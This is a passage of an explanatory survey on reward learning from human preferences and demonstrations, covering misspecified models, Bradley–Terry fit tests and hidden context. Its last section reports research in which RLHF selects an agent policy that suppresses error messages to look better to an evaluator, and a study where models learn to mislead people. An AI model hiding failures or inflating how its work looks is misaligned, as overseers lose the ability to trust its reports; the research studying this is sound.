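The first average is over possible datasets, and the second is over the situations that the person actually visits. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.03, the squared error is at most 0.06, so the distance is at most about 0.24. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so reducing the bound on the distance to a tenth requires a divergence 100 times smaller.

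Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If a person discounts at γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

Unlike Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4, this bound shrinks to zero with the discount error, but it is very loose for errors of realistic size. One of their own experiments has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the other discount factor is 0.97, the formula allows a divergence of 500 and therefore a squared error of 1,000/c. The squared error in that experiment cannot exceed 9, so the bound rules out nothing unless c is above 111.

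### What the experiments found

That experiment used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. An agent could head for a distant goal with a reward of 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint with a reward of 1, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The only unknown was the reward for the goal, which the learner estimated by trying 64 values between 1 and 4.

Hong and colleagues then gave the simulated demonstrator one of two biases. It either underestimated the risk of slipping, which made it head for the goal too readily, or discounted the future too heavily, which made it favour the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the estimated reward grew at most linearly with the divergence.

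The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. One simulated demonstrator misjudged the power of the sideways thrusters, and another had not finished learning the game. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner tried 32 values. It received ten independent samples of 10,000 observations each.

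In a test with real people, the experimenters collected flights from ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. The learner's behavioural model started as a near-perfect pilot, and the experimenters gradually mixed in the imitated human policy. The error in the reward shrank as the model got closer to the human policy.

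These results are good evidence that ordinary biases need not have extreme effects. But each experiment had only one unknown number, with a limited range that contained the true value. With a single unknown, a learner cannot raise one reward and lower another so that the two changes cancel, as they do in the difference between Tess and Mia.

### Why both sides can be right

In the commuter example, suppose the analyst already knows that the direct walk is worth 5 and the second leg of the café route is worth 4, and only has to estimate r, the value of the first leg. Mia behaves as if the café route were better by 0.6. With the wrong discount factor of 0.91, the analyst solves r + 0.91 × 4 − 5 = 0.6 and gets r = 1.96. The true value is 2, so the discount error of 0.01 causes an error of only 0.04 in r.

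The same calculation also gives 1.96 for Tess, although her true value is 92. The analyst assumed that the second leg is worth 4, but for Tess it is worth −96. Restricting the candidates protects against a wrong discount factor only if the restriction is correct.

Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards may prevent some of the theorems from applying. If only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, no two candidates differ by shaping, so the theorem about discounting may no longer apply. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, no two candidates differ by redistribution, so the theorem about dynamics may no longer apply. Skalse and Abate add that the true reward must be among the remaining candidates, and that a model can still lack robustness for other reasons.

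Their objections to Hong and colleagues are similar. Plain distance between parameters can be a poor measure of how different two rewards are. The assumption that a single reward fits the data best is false in most real problems. Hong and colleagues also don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold.

The last objection is the most serious for using the bound. Taken literally, the condition fails wherever the reward parameter does not affect what the person does, because the log-probability is then flat in that parameter. Even where the condition holds, c can be tiny. In a two-way Boltzmann choice, c equals the factor κ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues, so 2/c rises to about 300 if the gap between the options can reach 5.

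Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid. Going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. They suspect a weaker condition would be enough for a similar bound. They also warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

For a reward with a few well-chosen parameters, the evidence favours Hong and colleagues' optimistic view that a small violation causes a small error, though their formula is too loose to predict how small. For a flexible reward function learned from long sequences of behaviour, the trade-offs in Skalse and Abate's proofs remain possible, and a nearly correct model does not by itself prevent a large error. The theorems on discounting and dynamics matter less for chatbots that receive one score for a whole answer,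 because nothing is discounted and no further situation follows the answer.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

An analyst can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) opens with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet, which held more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

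The problem mainly affects demonstrations. When people compare two chatbot answers, the options are on the screen, but when they demonstrate a task, the learner has to guess which alternatives they considered, and each one adds a term to the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.

A robot that is wrong about which options a person had can infer the opposite of her preference. For example, a woman has to cross a field of lava and can take a path over 9 squares of it or one over 10. She dislikes lava, so she will usually take the path over 9. The robot believes she could have chosen paths over 2, 5 or 9 squares. It considers two possibilities, that each square is worth −1 or +1 to her, and it assumes β = 1. With the correct options, her choice of 9 favours the theory that she dislikes lava by 2.7 to 1. With the robot's options, the same choice favours the theory that she likes lava by about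 1,100 to 1, because she seems to have passed up two paths with less lava.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, with 24 trials for each kind of error. They compared a learner that had the wrong set of options with one that had the right set. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so a negative value means the mistake helped.

| The robot's assumed options | Could the person really choose the best option? | Mean regret |
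|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the policy enough to matter. The mean in the last row is high because of a few trials with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 trials. Only in this row can the person's choice be the worst item on the robot's list, as with the lava paths. When that happens, the robot learns the opposite of the truth.

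The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed sets turns every loss into an equal gain, provided the person would pick the same option from either set. If each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one, the expected regret is zero. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because people overlook options in systematic ways. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot allowed for routes that stop elsewhere too. This plausible bias caused a regret of 0.666.

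They advise erring on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst case less likely. In the lava example, adding the path over 10 squares to the robot's list cuts the odds for the wrong theory from about 1,100 to 1 to about 310 to 1. The robot still strongly favors the wrong theory, because its list still includes the short paths, which were not open to her.

Following this advice can also make mistakes in the robot's list of the person's options harder to notice. When a person picks something that isn't on the list, the mistake is obvious, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot switch to a safe default policy. A longer list makes that warning rarer, and a list that includes everything the person could do removes it altogether.

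## What if people's comparisons fit no single score?

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Sixty prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and 88 prefer B to C, so a majority prefers A to each of the others. If the annotators judge every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.99, B a score of 1.10 and C a score of 0. A policy trained on these scores will favour B.

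No three scores can reproduce these votes. The log-odds are about 0.41 for A over B and 1.99 for B over C. With a single score for each option, these would have to add up to 2.40 for A over C, so A would beat C 92 per cent of the time instead of 60. The fitted scores instead predict 47 per cent for A over B, 73 for A over C and 75 for B over C, each about 13 points off.

Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on why people voted this way. They may want different things, or they may want the same thing but find some differences between the options easier to see than others.

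### When a single score exists

A typical record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preference rates in such data if and only if each answer y has a positive number h(y) such that

(frequency of "y beats z") / (frequency of "z beats y") = h(y) / h(z)

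for every pair of answers that people compare under the same prompt. The score of y is then ln h(y).

Comparisons always fit a single score if the winner and the loser are drawn independently. Suppose a developer builds comparisons by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. The good generator produces A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and the bad one produces them 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. "A beats B" then has a frequency of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and "B beats A" has a frequency of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The ratio between them is 2.5, which equals A's win rate over its loss rate (0.5/0.2) divided by the same figure for B (0.3/0.3). Each output's score is the natural logarithm of its own figure, which gives 0.92 for A, 0 for B and −0.92 for C. These scores fit the data perfectly, but they describe the two generators and would be the same if every human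 reader preferred C.

The paper proposes testing whether the preferred and rejected answers are independent. A developer who makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one creates strong dependence, and should suspect that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for the resulting data. But dependence doesn't prove that no single score fits. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but only see pairs of similar length, the winner's length will predict the loser's, and the scores will still fit. Standard tests of conditional independence work for simple data but, according to the paper, may be difficult to apply to high-dimensional preference data.

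### What the fit recovers when no score exists

When the condition fails, fitting selects the closest wrong candidate, as in the canteen. The paper's projection theorem shows that the closest candidate is the one with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted preference rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

The learned ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to show people. In the opening example, if annotators compare B with C only half as often as the other pairs, A narrowly overtakes B, although nobody has changed their mind.

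A simulation in the paper shows that learned scores can settle down even when no scores fit the comparisons, so an engineer who checked only whether they had settled would miss the problem. The experimenters took a process that followed the Bradley–Terry model and altered it so that no scores fitted, while keeping the closest scores the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original process, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered one.

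### People with different aims

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion she applied or a momentary lapse. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count, the basis of a well-known voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another option.

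The 100 annotators in the opening example might hold these rankings:

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | A | B | C |
| 28 | B | C | A |
| 12 | B | A | C |
| 12 | C | A | B |

Every annotator is consistent and none makes a mistake. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 64 per cent, because B does well against C, so B ranks first. That ranking is defensible, since 28 people consider A the worst answer and only 12 say that of B. But the developer has adopted a voting rule without deciding to, and it has the known weakness that voters can gain by lying. If nine of the 48 people in the top row falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 59.5 per cent and A, their favourite, comes first.

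Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grant gains users 1.2 units on average, but the majority vote against it, and its fitted score is 1.39 below the score for leaving it out. With only two options, the fitted scores reproduce the votes perfectly, so no test of fit can detect the problem.

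Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fit can get that ranking wrong even when a majority favours the more beneficial option in every pair. But if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, the fit ranks the options by average benefit under a mild condition. The ranking can go wrong when the context, like the grant, matters much more for some options than for others.

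### Close options and hidden differences

The same votes could come from annotators who would all agree if they looked closely enough. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

ℓ = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see if she took in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much that difference affects her choice. The default η covers other influences, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model holds and only the scale of the scores changes.

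The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information it requires. In the standard version, β is 1 divided by the cost of information. The paper presents its formula as a simplification motivated by the theory, not derived from it.

An even split of votes can then mean that the options are close, with Δ near zero, or that the difference is large but annotators miss it, with β near zero. The second case can occur when a fluent answer contains a bug in code that no annotator runs. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases.

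Hidden differences can also take many votes to measure. Suppose an analyst knows the gap is either +1 or −1 and wants to identify the sign correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Any method needs at least 4 votes if β is 1 and at least 324 if β is 0.1, and no number of votes is enough if β is 0.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In the paper's main example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The attention multiplier is ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C and 5ε for B against C, where ε is a small positive number. For instance, B and C might be two versions of the same text with one obvious difference, while A is organised differently and takes effort to compare with either. The log-odds are

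- A over B: ε × 1 = ε
- A over C: (ε/2) × 2 = ε
- B over C: 5ε × 1 = 5ε.

All three are positive, so every majority is right. The sum around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. No single score fits, because this sum is not zero.

For small log-odds, maximum likelihood is approximately a least-squares fit. With C's score set to 0 and equal numbers of votes on each pair, the scores x for A and y for B minimise

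(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B first. B gets credit for beating C decisively, even though the win was decisive only because the difference was easy to see.

By Borda count, B stays ahead until ε reaches about 0.63, so the reversal doesn't require a tiny ε. At ε = 0.4, A beats each of B and C 59.9 per cent of the time, and B beats C 88.1 per cent of the time, which almost exactly matches the votes in the opening example. B is a reasonable compromise if those votes came from people with different aims, but the wrong answer if they came from uneven attention. Even if a test shows that no single score fits the votes, we need information beyond the votes to tell which explanation is right.

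### Testing the cycles

A score exists exactly when every cycle sum is zero. If there is a score, the score differences cancel around any loop. Conversely, if every sum is zero, we can construct a score by giving one item zero and every other item the sum of the log-odds along any path to it from the first. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths to the same item together form a loop. When the comparisons link all the items, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus one.

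Estimated log-odds contain noise, so their cycle sums are never exactly zero. The paper therefore measures how much of the data the best scores leave unexplained, and compares it with what noise alone would produce:

1. Estimate the log-odds for each pair from its votes.
2. Find the scores that fit these log-odds best by least squares, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often.
3. Add up the squared errors, with the same weights, and divide by the weighted sum of the squared log-odds. The result is the cyclic share.
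4. Fit a Bradley–Terry model, simulate the same number of votes from it many times, and see how often the simulated share is as large as the real one.

In the three-item example, each error is 5ε/3 in size. The squared errors add up to 25ε²/3 and the squared log-odds to 27ε², so the cyclic share is 31 per cent.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applies this to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots, and treats each chatbot as a single item. It excludes ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which leaves 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops. The cyclic share was 4.2 per cent. The average was 2.5 per cent in 2,000 simulations where the Bradley–Terry model holds, and few of them reached 4.2 per cent (p = 0.008).

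The misfit is probably real, but it is small. After a correction for noise, using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a possible 1 bit for a yes-or-no vote. The evidence for the misfit is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

The cause is uncertain. The excess was largest for coding prompts, smaller for creative ones and absent for mathematical ones. The paper suggests this order may reflect limited attention, but the coding result alone is not statistically significant, and mathematical answers can be hard to check too. Pooling different kinds of prompts could also produce the cycles. If one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry, and different pairs happened to face different prompts, the overall win rates may not fit any single score.

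### A test with a known detection limit

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, designed a test and proved how small a deviation it can detect. They imagine a walker who moves between items. From item i, she moves to item j with a probability proportional to p, the rate at which j beats i, and otherwise she stays where she is. Let πᵢ be the share of time she spends at i in the long run. Provided that the order of presentation doesn't matter, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when every compared pair satisfies

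(πᵢ + πⱼ) × p = πⱼ.

The test adds up the squared departures from this equation. If j won Z of k comparisons with i, the pair contributes

(πᵢ + πⱼ)² × Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + πⱼ² − 2πⱼ(πᵢ + πⱼ) × Z/k,

with the shares π estimated from the data. The obvious estimate of p² would be (Z/k)², but this is too large on average and would make noise look like misfit. The fraction Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) corrects for that. It also requires dividing by k − 1, so the test has to drop any pair that people compared only once.

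Suppose three chess players form a circle in which each wins 7 out of 10 games against the next. Each player's share is 1/3, and each pairing contributes about +0.007. A pairing that ended 5–5 would contribute −0.012. When the model holds, the positive and negative contributions roughly cancel.

The theory doesn't say exactly how large the total must be before an analyst should reject the model. Makur and Singh find a threshold by shuffling the data in ways that would make no difference if the model were true:

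1. For each pair, pool all the comparisons and randomly reassign which item came first (or played at home).
2. Start at a random item and draw one of its comparisons at random. If the opponent won, move to the opponent; otherwise draw again. Continue until the path returns to its start, and then replace the results along this loop with results that run the opposite way.
3. Repeat both kinds of shuffle many times and recalculate the total after each round. The threshold is the value that 95 per cent of these totals fall below.

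Reversing loops is valid because the Bradley–Terry model makes a loop and its reverse equally likely. For the kitchen robot, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.881 × 0.731 × 0.047, or about 3 per cent. The chance that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C is 0.119 × 0.269 × 0.953, which is also about 3 per cent.

If people compare all n items with one another k times per pair, the smallest deviation that the test can reliably detect scales as

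1/√(nk).

No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Doubling either the number of items or the number of comparisons per pair lowers the limit by about 30 per cent.

The deviation here is roughly the root-mean-square gap between the real win rates and the nearest Bradley–Terry rates, taken over all pairs, so a large failure in one pair can go unnoticed. With 100 items and 10 comparisons per pair, 1/√(nk) is about 0.03. If a single pair, possibly the two best answers, is off by 30 percentage points and all the others fit, the root-mean-square gap is only about 0.004.

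Small deviations can also change a ranking. Makur and Singh construct cases where a deviation on the scale of the detection limit makes the walker's ranking disagree with the Borda count. However, the two items that swap places are nearly tied, since their expected numbers of wins across all opponents differ by only 0.01.

The test gave sensible answers on sports results. For one-day cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the total exceeded the threshold for most of the periods examined. Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage, which a single skill score per team can't represent. Results for fifteen American football teams fitted such scores well over short periods but not long ones, probably because the teams' skills changed.

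### Trying other curves

Perhaps a single score exists and only the logistic curve is wrong. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to any model in which i beats j with probability F(wᵢ − wⱼ), where wᵢ is item i's score and F is a curve the analyst chooses in advance. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the normal curve gives the model psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

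The analyst fits the scores on half of the comparisons and tests them on the other half. If i won Z of the k comparisons in the second half, and F is the predicted win rate, the pair contributes

Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F × Z/k.

On average this equals the squared gap between the real and the predicted win rate. The split means a pair needs at least three comparisons in total. When people compare every pair, the detection limit again scales as 1/√(nk). For sparser designs, such as a single ring of items, the proven upper and lower limits don't match, so the best achievable detection limit is unknown.

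Makur and Singh also ran this test on Chatbot Arena votes, repeating it with many random splits of the data. They started with the five chatbots that appeared most often and worked up to 21. The result exceeded the threshold in about 10 per cent of the splits for small groups and about 60 per cent for 21 chatbots. They suggest rating chatbots in groups of about nine.

The normal curve had the same problem as the logistic one, so the choice of curve is unlikely to be the main cause. The increase may overstate how quickly the fit gets worse, because the test also becomes more sensitive as items are added. Because Makur and Singh kept track of which answer came first, some of the misfit may come from a preference for one position rather than from cycles among the chatbots.

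### Looking for hidden context without repeated votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a check that works even if people compare each pair only once. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) ),

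where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the recorded votes most probable. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large σ. The analyst then calculates

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

This is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. A low value suggests that something outside the text is affecting the votes.

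They tested the check on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion applied. The categorical version in the table replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of score levels.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
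|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But there is no natural cut-off, since an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other. An analyst can compare datasets under the same version but can't conclude much from a single value. A low r² also doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, because harmless noise that affects every answer equally would lower it too.

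Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer in 25 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness. Using the categorical version and scoring each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution reduced the figure to 13 per cent. This method judged helpfulness with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

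### What the tests miss

Most language-model datasets contain very little data that the cycle tests can use. In HH-RLHF, each prompt comes with two answers and one vote. One pair and two items give 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 loops, and Makur and Singh's test would drop the pair anyway.

Some datasets do contain cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses 89,625 comparisons labelled by an AI judge across 15,053 prompts, or about six per prompt. But one label per pair isn't enough to distinguish a real cycle from noise. If three answers are equally good, one vote on each pair will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

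A developer could fix this by collecting repeated votes on a small sample of prompts. About 35 votes on each of the three pairs would detect the cycle in the opening example four times out of five, by the usual normal approximation. A cycle a quarter as strong would take roughly 16 times as many votes. Without repeated votes, a failure to reject the Bradley–Terry model is almost no evidence that the model is right.

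More votes don't help against a bias toward some feature of the answers themselves, such as a familiar format. The bias becomes part of each answer's score and leaves every cycle sum at zero, as it did with the canteen diners who ordered one dish wherever it appeared on the menu. If everyone shares the bias, the r² check misses it too, because a shared bias shifts the mean score without changing the spread.

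### Giving up the single score

General preference models avoid this misfit because they don't assume that each answer has a single score. They take a prompt and two answers and predict how often people would prefer one to the other, so they can represent cycles. A developer can then use the model to train a policy whose answers would be preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy, an approach known as Nash learning from human feedback. In the opening example, the policy would always answer A, which beats both alternatives. If the preferences formed a cycle, the policy would choose among the answers at random.

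This corrects the reversal if uneven attention caused it. If the annotators had different aims, it replaces one voting rule with another. It doesn't help with the Pell Grant example, since a general model would also learn that 80 per cent of users vote against mentioning the grant. Such a model would also learn a shared taste for familiar formats as accurately as a reward model does. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* argues more broadly that a model can predict people's choices correctly without recovering the reward behind them.

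The extra freedom also has a drawback. For 32 items, a single-score model has 31 numbers to estimate, while a fully general model has one for each of the 496 pairs. A score learned from some comparisons constrains the predictions for all the others. Without that constraint, a policy in training has more opportunities to exploit pairs that the model gets wrong. Formenti and colleagues state that preference models are more prone to such exploitation than reward models, but they support this with a heuristic argument, not an experiment comparing the two.

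Experiments by Formenti and colleagues do show that general preference models make many mistakes and that a search can find them. The average prediction of five such models disagreed with the AI judge on 24.3 per cent of new comparisons, and on 40.6 per cent of the tenth where the five differed most. To search for mistakes, they then trained two language models, one to write answers that would make the five disagree and the other to write answers that would not. This made mistakes easier to locate. The share of comparisons that combined high disagreement with a wrong verdict rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent, while the share of wrong verdicts over all comparisons fell from 34.3 to 19.4 per cent.

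On the Chatbot Arena votes, a general model could gain only about 0.0013 bits per vote, which is a weak reason to accept a greater risk of exploitation. But that figure is an average over whole chatbots, and individual answers to hard questions might form much stronger cycles. A developer who has repeated votes on such questions can measure the cycles before deciding whether to use a general model. With only one vote per pair, the developer can't tell whether the model's cycles come from people's preferences or from its own errors.

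## What if evaluators miss something, or the data omit who they are?

Suppose an AI agent installs some software and an evaluator judges its work by reading the log. If the agent hides an error message, she may prefer that run to one that shows the same error. Her comparisons can be consistent and pass every cycle test, but the scores fitted to them measure how good the log looks rather than how well the installation went.

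Consistent votes can also mislead when the dataset doesn't record who cast them, as with the medical experts who ask specialised questions and like jargon.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. From her observations she forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced them. She averages the return over these possibilities and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with these averages in place of the true returns. The learner interprets her choices as if she had seen everything.

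If each course of events s always produces the same observations o(s), the learner recovers, up to an additive constant,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

Here G is the true return, and the sum is over every course of events s′. A policy's true value is its average G, and its apparent value is its average G_obs. A policy that maximises its apparent value maximises how good its work looks to this evaluator.

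If the evaluator knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly about it, she could estimate its average return without observing anything, and the two values would agree. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's average errors. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

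- deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value
- overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value.

Neither definition refers to intentions. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets her adviser for one hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, her adviser is better informed, but she gets less useful advice.

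Their Theorem 4.5 applies when RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy does not maximise apparent value. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻.

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem classifies these failures but doesn't predict how often they occur or how much they reduce true value.

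### A hidden error message

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The return is 1 if it stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA also works, and −4 if CUDA fails with a visible error. If CUDA fails and the agent has suppressed the error, the return is −4 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

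A suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. An evaluator who sees that log assigns probability h to it hiding a failure. Suppose r = 1, h = 0.5 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. She then values the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, show errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
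| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and the evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5. In general, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever h, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a log with no visible errors conceals a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is about 0.83, so an evaluator who puts that probability at 80 per cent still rewards hiding errors.

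Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time and h is 0.9. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the evaluator estimates its return as 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying CUDA and showing errors has both an actual and an estimated return of −2.5, so RLHF selects that policy. The agent tries an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator would otherwise suspect a hidden failure. This is called overjustification, and here it lowers the actual return by 3.5.

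### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could build them into the behavioural model. Lang and colleagues prove that the evaluator's comparisons would then determine the returns up to a constant and an "ambiguity". The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes.

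In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. If we add 100 to the return for success with suppression and subtract 100 from the return for success without it, all her choices stay the same. A policy trained on the altered returns would suppress errors, and no number of comparisons could rule those returns out.

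In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only failures, so if it doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it successfully or never tried. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but that the evaluator would rather not read. Here the other comparisons remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns. Their bound weakens when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

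They tested four settings with a simulated evaluator. In the table, "belief" means h for CUDA and, for NumPy, the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent success.

| Task | Chance of success | Belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 | Tries CUDA, shows errors | Stops after driver (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 | Stops after Python | Installs with default log (best) |
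| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 | Installs with long log | Installs with default log (best) |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the second row's success to luck, because the CUDA ambiguity is present there too.

The corrected learner received the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, which no real developer has. Lang and colleagues also concede that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

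### Relabelling with more information

Real evaluators make similar mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised evaluators' approval of a model's output without necessarily making it more correct, and they became substantially more likely to accept wrong output.

A developer can check for this by giving evaluators the missing information and asking them again. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on feedback given right after the conversation, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers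 learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot's training feedback | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. The chatbots' first ratings are nearly the same, but their second ratings differ by more than a point. For the chatbot in the top row, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

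People gave the ratings in the table, but a language model acting as a judge supplied the feedback for training. The study therefore shows how people respond to the two chatbots, not what the chatbots would have learned from human feedback. The missing information was also a single fact that was easy to reveal. A developer can't reveal an error she hasn't noticed, so relabelling tests only for omissions she already suspects.

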